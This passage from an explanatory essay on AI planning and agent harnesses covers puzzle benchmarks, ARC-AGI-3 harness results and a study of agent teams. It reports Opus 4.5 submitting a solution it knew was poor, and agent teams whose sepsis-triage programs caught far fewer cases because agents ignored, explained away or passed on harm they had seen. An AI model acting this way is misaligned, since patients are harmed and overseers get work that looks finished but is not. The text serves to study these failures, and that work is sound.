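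On easy puzzles, models without reasoning did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning helped on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain puzzle size, accuracy collapsed to zero for both kinds of model. Near that point, the reasoning models began to use fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had tokens left. When the researchers supplied the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

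Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test didn't separate planning from writing out long answers. With 15 disks, Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves, and some models stopped, writing that the list would be too long. When Lawsen asked for a program that prints the moves, models wrote a correct one. Lawsen also pointed out that Apple had marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

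The objection about impossible puzzles is right, but the one about length explains only some of the failures. At roughly 10 tokens per move, the solution to Tower of Hanoi with ten disks takes about 10,000 tokens, well within Apple's limit of 64,000, yet the models' accuracy had already collapsed by that point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves to solve.

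A later replication, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025), supported parts of both arguments. Models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks when they could give the solution in stages, so output length wasn't the only problem. But they easily solved River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs once the researchers used only solvable versions.

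Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning because a short, well-known rule gives every move. Supplying the rule barely helped, so the models' main difficulty was probably carrying it out. MAKER later carried it out for a million moves by using a separate model call for each one. The failure at an 11-move river crossing is better evidence of weak planning, but that model dates from early 2025.

### Games without instructions

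ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, tests planning when the model has no rule to recall. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions, so the agent has to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. The agent's score depends on how far it gets and how few actions it needs.

Every frontier model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark launched, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. GPT-6 Astra later scored 62.7% in the standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward.

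ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also reports results with a "provider adapter", a harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between calls and compacts long conversations. The harness adds no planner, roles or knowledge of the games.

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, provider adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
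| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The adapter raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by 80 at low effort, and it was cheaper at every setting. With reasoning turned off (bottom row), the score still rose by more than 60 points, even though there was presumably little or no hidden reasoning to preserve. This suggests that much of the gain comes from keeping the conversation. In the standard harness, the model may have to rediscover any rule it didn't write down.

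Astra plays these games very well when it has that record. At maximum effort with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of the levels it completed. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapter.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from an official score of 30.16% to 99.95%. The harness stored every board in a log and let the model search it, write scripts and plan its moves. The model wrote 734 scripts over 25 games. Strands Agents presents the jump as intelligence that a model can't use without a harness. But the two scores are probably from different games, because official scores normally come from hidden games and 25 is the number of public ones. A harness designer can study public games in advance, and ARC Prize itself reached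 95.3% on them with a harness that contained as much human knowledge as possible.

Even a perfect score on these games is limited evidence about long projects. People in ARC Prize's tests played about nine games in 90 minutes, or about ten minutes each. The games also behave predictably and have definite goals, unlike most work that lasts for weeks.

### Can a heavier harness make things worse?

A harness can hurt planning, most obviously by making a poor plan harder to abandon. In one of METR's runs, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code wrote a four-step plan and realised only at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, but submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model was reluctant to reopen items it had already ticked off.

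More structure can also cost a lot for little benefit. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists results that developers reported for the public games. In March, a single agent that searched game logs and wrote Python scripts scored 50.2%. In May, a team with six fixed roles scored 38.1% for $18,000, and in July another coding agent scored 99.0% for $400. The leaderboard doesn't list the models behind most entries, so a better model may explain much of the July result.

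A team of agents can neglect part of the goal even when every agent does its own job. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same work to a single Claude agent and to a team of nine. In the team, a project manager divided the work among eight programmers, who couldn't message one another.

In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than an average of $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. To meet the 95% goal, the program had to catch 27 of them, which would cost at least $1,445 per patient. A program that stayed within budget could treat only 14 patients, so it would miss at least half of the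 cases. The agents knew both goals and had to choose a compromise.

Teams of agents generally put less weight on safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, building a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17. So stronger models did not consistently do better or worse in teams.

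Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams ran the complete program on real data less often, so they saw the harm less often. When they did see it, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's responsibility.

Across the five models, single agents caught 24 points more cases than teams. The difference was only 4 points among runs that matched on whether any agent had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it. That fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since generally more careful runs might both take these steps and produce safer programs. On the recommender, only Opus 4.7 showed a consistent link of this kind.

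| Setup for the sepsis job | Extra cases caught, compared with the basic team |
|---|---|
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Team with a written safety specification | 15.2 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 points |
| Team with both the specification and the lead | 31.8 points |
| Single agent | 24.1 points |

One of the eight programmers was the safety lead, who was responsible for the whole system and allowed to change any file. The specification seems to have worked by making each agent more cautious in its own part. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

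These experiments used only Claude models, and a single agent could do the whole job. In that case, the simplest remedy is to use one agent instead of a team. For a project too large for one agent, a safety lead may be the practical substitute.

### Is the harness or the model the limit?

Chen and colleagues argue that the harness is often what limits how long a task an agent can complete. If so, a better harness should help most models, and an older model in a good harness should sometimes match a newer one in a poor harness. Lewis's results fit this view because the same changes helped several models. The large effect of the provider adapter also fits.

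The opposing view is that better models can do for themselves what harnesses used to do, so each part of a harness should become less useful with every generation until developers can remove it without loss. The disappearance of navigation tools and critics from Pokémon harnesses fits this prediction, as does the finding that missing tools made little difference to Opus 5's performance. Liu and Han also cite a study of one harness in which 35 successive releases nearly doubled token use without significantly improving a fixed model's score. According to an August 2026 remark on Willison's blog, spending much time improving a harness had felt silly before Fable, because a new model would soon arrive at the same price or less and cover up most of the problems. Fable's higher price weakens that argument, since waiting for a better model may no longer be the cheaper option.

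The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence that both the model and the harness matter. Moving from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra added about 62 points without the adapter, and giving Astra the adapter added another 36 at the same effort. The comparison lacks a score for GPT-5.5 with the adapter. A score near 100% would mean that the older model had mostly lacked memory, and a score near zero would mean that it couldn't work out the games.

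The two views conflict less if we separate decisions from information. A model can learn to divide up a task, choose a strategy or notice that it is stuck, and a harness that makes those decisions for it then becomes unnecessary or even harmful. But no model can use a result that the harness has deleted or open a file without a tool. This distinction fits most of the evidence here, but training can also make a model dependent on the harness it practised in. Liu and Han cite a study in which such models lost up to 29 points when they moved to another harness.

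Very large projects differ because developers use teams of agents partly to save time. Even a model that plans well alone would take weeks over work that 64 agents can finish in days. Making sure that the parts serve the original goal then becomes a separate job, which no agent had in the basic teams that Srinivasan and colleagues tested.
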